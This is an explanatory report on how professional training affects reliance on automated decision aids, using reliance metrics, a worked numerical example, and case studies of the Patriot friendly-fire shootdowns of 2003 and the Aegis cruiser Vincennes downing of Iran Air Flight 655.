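# How professional training shapes reliance on AI decision aids in the military, aviation and medicine

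## What reliance on a decision aid is, and how it is measured

A decision aid is a system that recommends a judgment or an action, which a person can accept or reject. For example, a warship's software labels a radar contact as hostile, a cockpit display shows a command to climb, or a hospital program marks a patch on an X-ray as a likely tumour. Some aids follow rules that engineers wrote decades ago, while newer ones were trained on data. With either kind, the user will sooner or later disagree with the aid, and the military, aviation and medicine differ in what they teach trainees to do when that happens.

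*Automation bias* means giving an automated recommendation more weight than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of US Army cadets, uses the standard definitions of both. A person makes a *commission error* by following a wrong recommendation, and an *omission error* by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a radiologist makes a commission error by calling healthy tissue a tumour because the program marked it, and an omission error by missing a tumour because the program did not mark it. *Complacency* is the related habit of checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, traces complacency to attention, since it appears when manual tasks compete with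 the automated one. The review finds it in experts as well as beginners, and concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

*Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Some researchers call it algorithm aversion. Others call it disuse, a term from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished the *misuse* of automation, meaning over-reliance, from its *disuse*, meaning neglect. They named false alarms as the common cause of disuse. Designers often forget the base rate, or how common the condition is, when they set an alarm's sensitivity.

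*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from breast cancer screening in which most alarms are false because the disease is rare. The test catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women have cancer. Among 1,000 women, it flags 8 of the 10 who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who don't, so only about 7% of its alarms are true. Anyone who works with such a test for a few months sees mostly false alarms, and may stop looking closely at the true ones too.

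*Calibrated reliance* means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Many researchers instead define good reliance by the outcome, as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this conflates a person's belief about how often the aid is right with their skill at reading the case at hand. If an officer follows advice that has a 95% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, counting outcomes would classify this as over-reliance, even though the officer judged well and was unlucky.

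### Curriculum, doctrine and experience

When a crew follows bad advice from a decision aid, the cause may be the crew's training curriculum, the organisation's doctrine, or the crew's months of experience with the aid. The curriculum is the instruction and practice that trainees receive. Doctrine is the organisation's official guidance on how people should use a system, including its default modes and who makes the decisions. Experience is what people learn afterwards from how the system behaves, without an instructor present.

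Kahn and colleagues argue that operator passivity is more accurately blamed on human error than on the software, which critics often blame. They make an exception where standard procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. Operators who do so are following the organisation's instructions, and a new training course will not fix a fault that comes from doctrine. Informal pressure can have a similar effect. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows that the best rule for someone who knows the aid's accuracy, and has a fair sense of their own, is to follow the aid whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the aid's accuracy. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, that means switching to its answer unless they are more than 90% sure of their own. Suppose that a superior frowns on visible reliance, and that the disapproval matters as much to the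 worker as ten points of accuracy. The worker will then keep answers they are only 80 to 90% sure of, although switching would make them right more often. A superior who rewards reliance pushes people to follow the aid even when their own answer is more likely to be right.

Experience with an aid can also increase or decrease reliance. People make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. So a very good aid can cause the bias even if instructors warn against it. Von Felten and colleagues saw the opposite effect. They had 46 members of the British public diagnose imaginary patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two programs in turn. Both programs were right in exactly half of the cases shown, but one spread its errors evenly,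 while the other kept suggesting dengue, which is very rare in Europe. Nobody told the participants about this pattern, but they apparently noticed it. They took correct advice that contradicted them only 12% of the time when it came from the program that kept suggesting dengue, against 55% with the other program.

### The two measures

Those percentages come from a pair of measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed. The person first answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Only two kinds of case count:

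- *Relative AI reliance* looks at the cases in which the person was first wrong and the aid was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* looks at the cases in which the person was first right and the aid was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Under-reliance is 1 minus the first measure, and over-reliance is 1 minus the second. Medical researchers already had a name for over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a measure of automation bias that counts "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment.

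Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the aid agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid. The older method is to count how often people's final answers matched correct or incorrect advice, which counts every such initial agreement as good judgment.

In their own experiment, 200 people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who saw the advice without any explanation scored 29.6% on relative AI reliance and 71.9% on relative self-reliance, so they mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The experimenters had picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, compared with the program's usual 14%. The participants ended up slightly less accurate with the advice than without it.

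These measures require people to give a first answer before seeing the recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions have no such step, because the recommendation arrives with the case. People may also cling to an answer once they have committed to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used lay people, often on tasks in which they had neither expertise nor anything at stake. Such experiments show how the measures work, but they are weak evidence of how a trained pilot or surgeon would score.

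### A worked example

Suppose that a trainee and an aid each give a yes-or-no answer to 1,000 cases. The aid is right in 900 and the trainee, working alone, in 800, and their errors are independent of each other. Then both are right in 720 cases (90% of 800) and both wrong in 20. Only the aid is right in 180 cases, and only the trainee in 80. Since the 740 cases of agreement settle themselves, everything turns on the other 260:

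Correct answers = 720 + (180 × relative AI reliance) + (80 × relative self-reliance)

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same formula in a slightly different notation.

| What the trainee does on disagreement | Correct of the 180 | Correct of the 80 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 80 | 800 |
| Always defers to the aid | 180 | 0 | 900 |
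| Discriminates perfectly | 180 | 80 | 980 |
| Switches in 70% of the 180 and 30% of the 80 | 126 | 56 | 902 |
| Switches in 50% of the 180 and 10% of the 80 | 90 | 72 | 882 |

The fourth row describes a fairly capable trainee, who scores 70% on both measures. The fifth describes the same trainee after a course in general scepticism that presents many examples of machine failure. The course worked by the usual standard for such courses, since the trainee now accepts wrong advice in 8 cases instead of 24. But the trainee also rejects right advice in 90 cases instead of 54. The total number of correct decisions therefore falls by 20, to fewer than the trainee would have made by always accepting the advice.

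Berger and colleagues use two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. The first, d′, measures how well a person separates right advice from wrong, with 0 meaning no ability. The second, c, measures a person's general leaning, with positive values for people who tend to reject advice. By their formulas, the sceptical course raises the trainee's d′ from about 1.05 to 1.28 and c from 0 to 0.64. The trainee gets better at telling good advice from bad but does worse overall, because they also become more inclined to reject advice and the aid is usually right.

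Experiments show the same trade-off. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI that played devil's advocate, a rough counterpart to the sceptical course. It lowered over-reliance and raised under-reliance whether the AI was performing well or badly. Explanations tend to have the opposite effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved reliance overall by two to four percentage points, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, and this effect did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Evaluating a course by only one of the two measures will miss this.

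If anything, most people already resemble the sceptical trainee. Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, some made by dermatologists and endoscopists and many by lay people. When advice contradicted their first answer, people followed it 34% of the time if it was correct and kept their answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. With those rates, the total in the worked example is 845, which is better than the trainee alone but well short of the aid.

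### Obey, doubt or discriminate

A curriculum can aim to teach trainees to follow the aid's advice, to doubt it, or to tell its good advice from its bad. Each aim can be rational, depending on accuracy, the time available and how serious each kind of error is.

Obedience makes sense when the aid is more accurate than the person and the person cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the aid's errors are random and follow no detectable pattern. A person should then always follow the aid if it is better on average and never if it is worse. In the worked example the aid is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%, so a trainee who knows nothing more about a case should defer every time. The argument for obedience is stronger when time is short. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who had 25 seconds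 disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. A crew with ten seconds may have no chance to use whatever ability it has to spot the aid's errors. Even with enough time, the capable trainee in the table gains just 2 correct answers in 1,000 over blind deference, and has to think through 260 disagreements to get them. If that effort matters much, obedience is the better policy, although the obedient trainee makes all 100 of the aid's errors.

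Training should aim for doubt when the person is more accurate than the aid. If the numbers in the example are swapped, so that the trainee is right in 900 cases and the aid in 800, the same sceptical course raises the total from 902 to 922. With a better aid, doubt quickly lowers accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if people override a 90% accurate aid without being able to tell right advice from wrong, accuracy falls by eight points for every ten-point drop in acceptance. Nobody who accepts 80% of that aid's recommendations or fewer can beat it, however well they choose which ones to override.

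Doubt can still be justified when one kind of error does more harm than the other. The sceptical course prevented 16 wrong acceptances and caused 36 wrong refusals, so it does good overall if a wrong acceptance is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. The harm from an error depends on the advice. If firing on a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one pass, a crew should fire only when the chance that the target is hostile exceeds 90%, and it should accept advice to hold fire on much weaker evidence. A single rule of trust or distrust for the whole system would get one of those cases wrong. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues measure errors of reliance by the loss they cause rather than by their number.

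Discrimination has the highest possible score, 980 in the example, and it is the goal of *calibration training*, which is instruction or practice meant to produce calibrated reliance rather than simply more or less trust. Discrimination helps only if the aid's errors follow a pattern that people can learn, people have time to check, and they know things that the aid does not. It is easy to overestimate how often the last condition holds. The example assumed independent errors, but people and machines often get the same hard cases wrong. Suppose that the trainee is right in only 50 of the aid's 100 errors, not 80, with both accuracies unchanged. The capable trainee, still at 70% on both measures, now scores 890 and would do better to always follow the aid. Data pooled by Berger and colleagues suggest that such overlap is common. When one person had rightly disagreed with the AI, a second person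 who had not seen the advice agreed with the first only 47% of the time.

The evidence on people working with AI is discouraging for this third aim. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasizes a split in the results of an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, which covered mostly older systems. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the better of the two, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. People who could have done the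 job well without the aid seem to find discrimination easiest, which is an argument for teaching the job first.

Modern AI complicates this further because its errors follow patterns that people do not expect. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) calls the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they do well at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simple. A trainee who judges the machine like a colleague, and relaxes on cases that look easy, will relax on some that the machine gets wrong. Its errors also tend to look plausible, as Kahn and colleagues note, whereas older machines were more likely to fail in obvious ways.

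## Patriot: crews trained to trust automatic engagement

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. When the Army fielded the system in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, but it later made that mode the default. The Army began to teach crews that the system could be wrong only after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

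Most of the public account comes from one insider, Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He calls his account, *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), "a mostly personal story". Official inquiries support parts of it, but Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode eleven years before the shootdowns, so he had a stake in how people explained them.

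### What the operator decides in each mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where a tactical control officer and an assistant watch the display. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe separate settings for identifying a target and for firing at it. An engagement runs as follows:

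1. The radar detects an object, and the system follows it as a *track*.
2. The track gets an identity: friend, unknown or hostile. With manual identification the operator assigns it from the track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and from its reply to a coded query that friendly aircraft should answer. With automatic identification the computer assigns it from the same evidence.
3. The computer ranks the threatening tracks. In *semi-automatic* engagement it then waits, and no missile leaves until the operator authorises the shot. In *automatic* engagement it fires at any track that meets the set criteria, unless the operator stops it.
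4. In either mode, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot is a decision aid. If it misidentifies a target, the wrong shot follows only if the operator accepts the identification, which is a commission error. Automatic mode is *supervisory control*, in which the machine acts and a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. The operator's typical mistake there is to do nothing, because the system fires unless someone notices the misidentification in time. A slow or distracted crew therefore lets an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it lets its own missile hit a friendly aircraft.

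Hawley regards the semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond Hawk, Patriot's predecessor. But one of the main contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where planners would accept a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where there are many more chances to misidentify something. Yet once its automatic mode is on, the crew has few points at which to influence an engagement.

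### From forbidden mode to default

Before 1984, some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to fight. Hawley worked on development studies that recommended against using it on ordinary air threats because the firing rules were *brittle*, meaning they worked poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations. The guidance at fielding also directed crews not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because Safeguard's logic was already available and because it might be needed in a Cold War emergency.

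The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind about automatic engagement. The Army had been upgrading Patriot since 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and during the war Iraq fired Scuds, which are missiles of this kind. Such engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to direct, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley accepts that some situations call for this much automation, and warns that operators who restrict the system too much could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

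Hawley objects that the Army came out of the war "very full of itself" about Patriot and began to rely on automatic mode more than the evidence justified. Even the successes were in dispute. Theodore Postol, a physicist, told a House committee in 1992 that optical evidence pointed to high miss rates against the Scuds. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in which automatic mode misclassified or misidentified tracks and nearly caused friendly fire. None ended in a shootdown, and the Army did not act on the reports.

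In 1992 Hawley was working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air-defence school. After reading the research on people and automation, he concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He told the people who developed the system and its training, but "got nowhere". He also wrote a paper, which the laboratory published only in 2005. Meanwhile, the Army began using less experienced operating crews and gave them less training.

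Army guidance from 2002, quoted in a 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, made automatic engagement the default. One stated reason was that crews have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. That is a good argument for firing automatically at ballistic missiles, but only if the classification is correct, and both of the 2003 shootdowns began with a wrong one.

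### The Tornado and the F-18

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery's system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The rules allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and it shot the Tornado down.

Commanders responded by letting batteries stay in automatic mode but requiring them to put their launchers on standby, so that they could not fire. According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system could engage it. But with automatic mode still on, only the launchers' standby status prevented the system from firing. A routine order to make the launchers ready would now cause the system to fire at whatever it was tracking as a threat.

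The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a missile that destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker as it gets close. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker picked up a US Navy F-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

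The two shootdowns killed three people. By Hawley's count, they were two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements in the campaign, so at most 82% of the engagements were against real enemies, below the 90% threshold in the earlier example of firing on a friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to establish a rate, but they don't support firing on the system's identification alone.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and that an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. By elimination, that would be the Tornado incident. If so, a person accepted a wrong recommendation, and a different default mode would not have saved the aircraft. Hawley's account suggests automatic mode in both cases, so the point is unsettled. In the F-18 case, the director had not decided to shoot and lacked an accurate idea of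 what the system would do next, which does not fit the usual picture of automation bias.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that the evidence available at the time was enough to justify aborting the missile after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight bias and argues that in both cases the crews did what their training had taught them to do. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so in practice this took Patriot out of use. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but policy had moved from over-reliance to something close to disuse in a single campaign.

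### What the inquiries blamed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He believed crews showed an "absolute trust in automation". A team from the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and operate. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes the training problems the team found. The board of inquiry found the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and criticised the training for using "rote drills" when it should have exercised high-level judgment.

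Drills suit jobs with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up the equipment. In an air battle, the next step depends on how the crew interprets the situation. The Army nevertheless set its standards task by task, and Hawley and colleagues point out that a trainee could pass every task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle as a whole. Such a trainee would rely on the computer even without being told to, because someone who knows the procedure but can't recognise a wrong identification has no basis for overruling it. According to Hawley, the Army also explicitly told crews before 2003 to trust the system without question.

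The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, spread the blame more widely. According to Kahn and colleagues, it described a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and said Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly matched to the mission. The board's full report is classified, but the laboratory's team quoted two recommendations, which were to give operators more awareness and control of engagements and to improve the training.

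Training was probably a cause of the shootdowns, but technical faults came first in both cases. The battery would not have endangered the Tornado if the system had classified it correctly, or the F-18 if interference had not produced a false track. Training operators could not have removed those faults. At best, a better-trained crew could have stopped them from ending in a hit by questioning the classification, checking the mode before giving the order, or aborting the missile. Even that depends on what the displays show. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's warning that automation which filters information can hide the cues an expert needs, leaving the expert little better off than a novice.

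It is also impossible to separate the effect of the curriculum from those of doctrine and experience, because all three encouraged crews to trust the system. Doctrine made automatic fire the default, the drills rewarded correct procedure, and the Gulf War seemed to have proved that the system worked. Hawley adds that the command climate reinforced what crews had learned. A crew that had learned to question classifications might still have fired under the same guidance and commanders. A better test would compare two similar systems with different training. The closest comparison is with the Navy's Aegis, whose crews learned to make more of the decisions themselves.

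The case against the training also relies heavily on Hawley, who wrote the 1992 warning, was the lead author of the 2006 report and returned to the subject in 2017. The board of inquiry's harshest words come from that 2006 report, and Hawley had reason to pick out passages that agreed with his earlier prediction. He also reports that a senior warrant officer on the investigating team said the 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened". Still, the Defense Science Board also asked for better training, and it criticized the software and displays too, so it was not just repeating a psychologist's case. The claim that training was inadequate seems well supported, but nobody has shown the much stronger claim that better training would have saved either aircraft.

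### Eight months or thirty-one

To find out how limited the Army's standard was, Hawley and colleagues compared the preparation of US Patriot crews with that of Israeli Patriot crews and US en route air traffic controllers, whose work they considered similar.

| Job | Preparation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| US tactical control officer | About 4 months of Patriot courses, then as little as 4 months on the job | About 8 months |
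| US tactical control assistant | 19-week course, then as little as 4 months on the job | About 9 months |
| Israeli tactical control officer | Courses alternating with service in a unit | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years of apprenticeship | 28 to 40 months |

The totals for US crews somewhat overstate their training for air battles. More than half of the assistants' course dealt with maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for air battles. According to research cited in the report, a novice needs at least about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. At that rate, trainees would get about 1,700 hours in eight months, even if they did nothing but practise.

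Israeli officers train for longer before they qualify for the control station. Trainees start with four months of instruction, then spend four months to a year as junior assistants, who may only observe in the control station under supervision. Another two-month course makes them senior assistants. The best go on to seven months of officer training and return to their unit for a year as junior control officers. During that year they practice often in the simulator but do not serve on the crews that respond to real alerts. A two-month tactics course completes the 31 months. Officers continue to take practical examinations after that, and anyone who fails one is automatically taken off alert duty. These examinations are a form of *recurrent training*, which is training and checking repeated at set intervals after a person has qualified.

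Air traffic controllers are supervised much more closely than Patriot trainees were. At the academy, each student has roughly two instructors, one as a mentor and another to check particular skills. Controllers then work as apprentices until a mentor judges them ready to direct traffic alone. If they move to another centre, they have to repeat the on-the-job training, although experienced controllers may finish it faster.

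The comparison shows that two organisations with similar work thought it needed more than three times as much preparation time. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length. Their US figures are estimates from conversations with specialists, and the 31 months include ordinary service in a unit as well as instruction. The comparison also doesn't cover how often each group accepted a wrong identification or rejected a right one, so it can't show that longer preparation leads to better judgment.

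### Training for a system that is sometimes wrong

More training time alone would not have been enough, because crews could have spent it on more drills. Hawley and colleagues therefore also considered what to teach operators about a machine that is usually right. They note that a very reliable system makes operators complacent, which makes its rare failures more harmful. But teaching crews to distrust the system would not work either, because most of its recommendations will be correct, so operators need a level of trust between "blind faith and wholesale mistrust".

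The report's main suggestion is *situation-specific trust*, an idea from research by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman in 1997 and by Masalonis and Parasuraman in 1999. Crews would learn which conditions make the system's output doubtful, examine it closely in those conditions and rely on it elsewhere. Suppose that a system identifies 100 tracks, of which 90 are in clear conditions, where it is right 99% of the time, and 10 are in confusing conditions, where it is right 60% of the time. It will make about five errors in all, so an instructor could truthfully call it 95% reliable, but a crew that knew only that average wouldn't know which tracks to check. About four of the five errors will fall among the ten confusing tracks, so a crew that can recognize the confusing conditions can examine a tenth of the tracks and have a chance to catch about 80% of the errors.

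To teach this, the Army would have to know where the system fails. Hawley and colleagues cite Lee and See, who argued in 2004 that training should cover the automation's expected reliability, the causes of its failures, and how the circumstances of use affect them. The Army would need to test Patriot up to and beyond its limits and then be "brutally honest" with crews about the results. The report cites experiments in which people managed well with imperfect automation if they had learned beforehand how and why it goes wrong, although automation less than about 75% reliable was worse than none. It is at least possible to trace why a given track got the wrong identity when engineers wrote the system's firing logic, but the makers of a model that learned from data may not be able to say which conditions will cause it to fail.

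Crews would also need practice with situations they had not been warned about. The Defense Science Board asked for "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". The laboratory's team agreed, but said that adding the Tornado and the F-18 to the exercises would not be enough, because abnormal events soon become routine in training. Trainees learn to recognise a particular false track instead of learning that tracks can be false. After a scenario has been used about three times with the same group, the trainees recognise it and start to game the exercise rather than learn from it.

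Trainees learn from surprises only if they are allowed to make mistakes and an expert explains afterwards why a decision was good or bad. The team had seen a lot of unit training that was closer to free play, with crews working through a scenario without close supervision or useful feedback. A run of surprises without feedback could easily make crews hesitate over real missiles too, like the sceptical course in the worked example.

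The report leaves open whether people should learn the job on less automated equipment first. An automated system often does either all of the work or none of it, so beginners have no simple version to start on. Someone who has only watched the computer identify tracks may never learn to identify one, and will have little to contribute when the computer gets one wrong. The experiments on human-AI teams suggest the same argument for teaching the job before introducing the aid.

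Hawley and colleagues present these proposals as subjects for research and did not try any of them on Patriot crews. They say it is unclear whether even well-prepared operators could manage situation-specific trust. Laboratory studies have tested a simpler version, in which trainees see a machine fail before they have to rely on it.

### What had changed by 2017

Hawley's 2017 account lists several changes the Army had made since the shootdowns. He considered the most important to be its acceptance that the system is not always right. The Army had also added oversight of firing decisions to the chain of command. Official training no longer taught crews to trust the system without question. Instructors encouraged trainees to query it and showed them how to confirm or reject its identifications, and exercises included incidents like those of 2003.

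Much of what had made crews dependent on the system remained. Courses were not substantially longer. Most of the new material was added to old curricula, and the Army had not adopted the new approaches that reviewers had recommended. It still moved soldiers out of the control station before they were fully proficient. Soldiers who leave that early have little experience from which to learn when to rely on the system, so each new crew has to depend on what the course taught.

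The only evidence on how crews behaved after the changes comes from tests of Patriot's software upgrades. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators met something they had not seen or trained for. We would expect this if crews had learned to recognise past accidents but had not become much better at judging unfamiliar cases. Hawley gives no numbers, however, so we cannot tell whether the incidents had become rarer.

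Real operations are also hard to interpret because, in 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot. Any improvement in the safety of friendly aircraft could have come from that rule, even if crews judged the system's output no better than before. US policy also required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley says developers and users were content to claim they had met the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console. He is more pessimistic than he was in 2006. He no longer knows what adequate training for supervisory control would look like, and thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

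### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 put air-defence crews under the kind of pressure that had exposed the problems of 2003. On 1 March, US time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It did not name the weapon used and said that the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which covers losses up to at least September, also attributes the three losses to friendly fire.

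At first, the general consensus blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, which noted that the United States had supplied both the hardware and the training. But the Wall Street Journal, quoting three people familiar with the first reports, attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not confirm this, but said the damage to one aircraft was consistent with an air-to-air attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine carried a similar account from its own sources, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). If these reports are right, the case is not evidence about Patriot crews and should not be counted as a repeat of 2003.

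An American F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that another US aircraft had targeted it incorrectly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). This was not a Patriot case either, and the investigation is also still open.

Patriot was also involved in an incident in Bahrain on 9 March, but no friendly aircraft was hit. An explosion damaged about 60 homes and injured 32 people, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*. The Bahraini and US governments blamed an Iranian drone. Bahrain later said that a Patriot had helped intercept a drone over the area, as Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026) reported for Reuters. Academic researchers concluded that the battery was probably American-operated, according to Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast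 likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). If Bahrain's account is correct, the system had identified a real enemy target, and the harm came from intercepting it above people's homes. A crew's training might also affect that decision, but the public accounts do not establish which mode the battery was in or whether an operator authorised the shot.

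## Aegis: a navy that trained crews to decide for themselves

Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, is a combat system on cruisers and destroyers that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides the ship's own missiles against them. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems in their 2024 brief because both can do much the same things automatically, but the Army and the Navy run them differently. They say the Army organised itself to favour the system's decisions, and the Navy to favour those of its sailors. Yet an Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard.

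### Similar functions, different rules

Aegis has settings that correspond to Patriot's modes. The Navy calls most of them "doctrines", although they are software rules, not guidance for people.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The system identifies the track | One automatic mode | Three settings, for sending the coded query to aircraft, assigning an identity and removing clutter such as weather |
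| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

The differences lie in staffing, guidance and training. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual as evidence of a sceptical outlook. The manual warned that the identification, friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends the coded query and reads the reply, might well be malfunctioning. It also described training as "a never-ending process" that must continue until actions become "almost second nature".

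This is weaker evidence of scepticism than it looks. The second passage is about effort, and practising an action until it is second nature resembles the drills that investigators criticised on Patriot. The first passage ends with an instruction for crews that are short of time and have no correct IFF reply: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that follows this instruction may fire because it distrusts its equipment, so teaching people to doubt a machine makes them more cautious only if their fallback assumption is cautious.

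### Seven minutes over the Gulf

After an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, commanders revised the rules of engagement to stress that ships did not have to be shot at before responding. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and American ships had warnings of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

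On 3 July, Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, and headed towards the ship. The ship's missiles hit the airliner seven minutes later. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

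The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the aircraft. The airliner was transmitting in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. An operator checked it on a separate IFF unit that listened at a set distance, which had to be adjusted by hand to follow a target. The operator had set it to the area around the airport. The unit briefly picked up a code in Mode II, a military mode, that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The code most likely came from an F-14 on the ground, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The operator announced an F-14, and another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

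The second mistake concerned altitude. In the last minute or so before launch, a petty officer began calling out over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although the tapes show that it was climbing steadily.

| | Ship's data tapes | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode III only | Mode II as well, with a code linked to F-14s |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,000 to 8,000 feet and descending |
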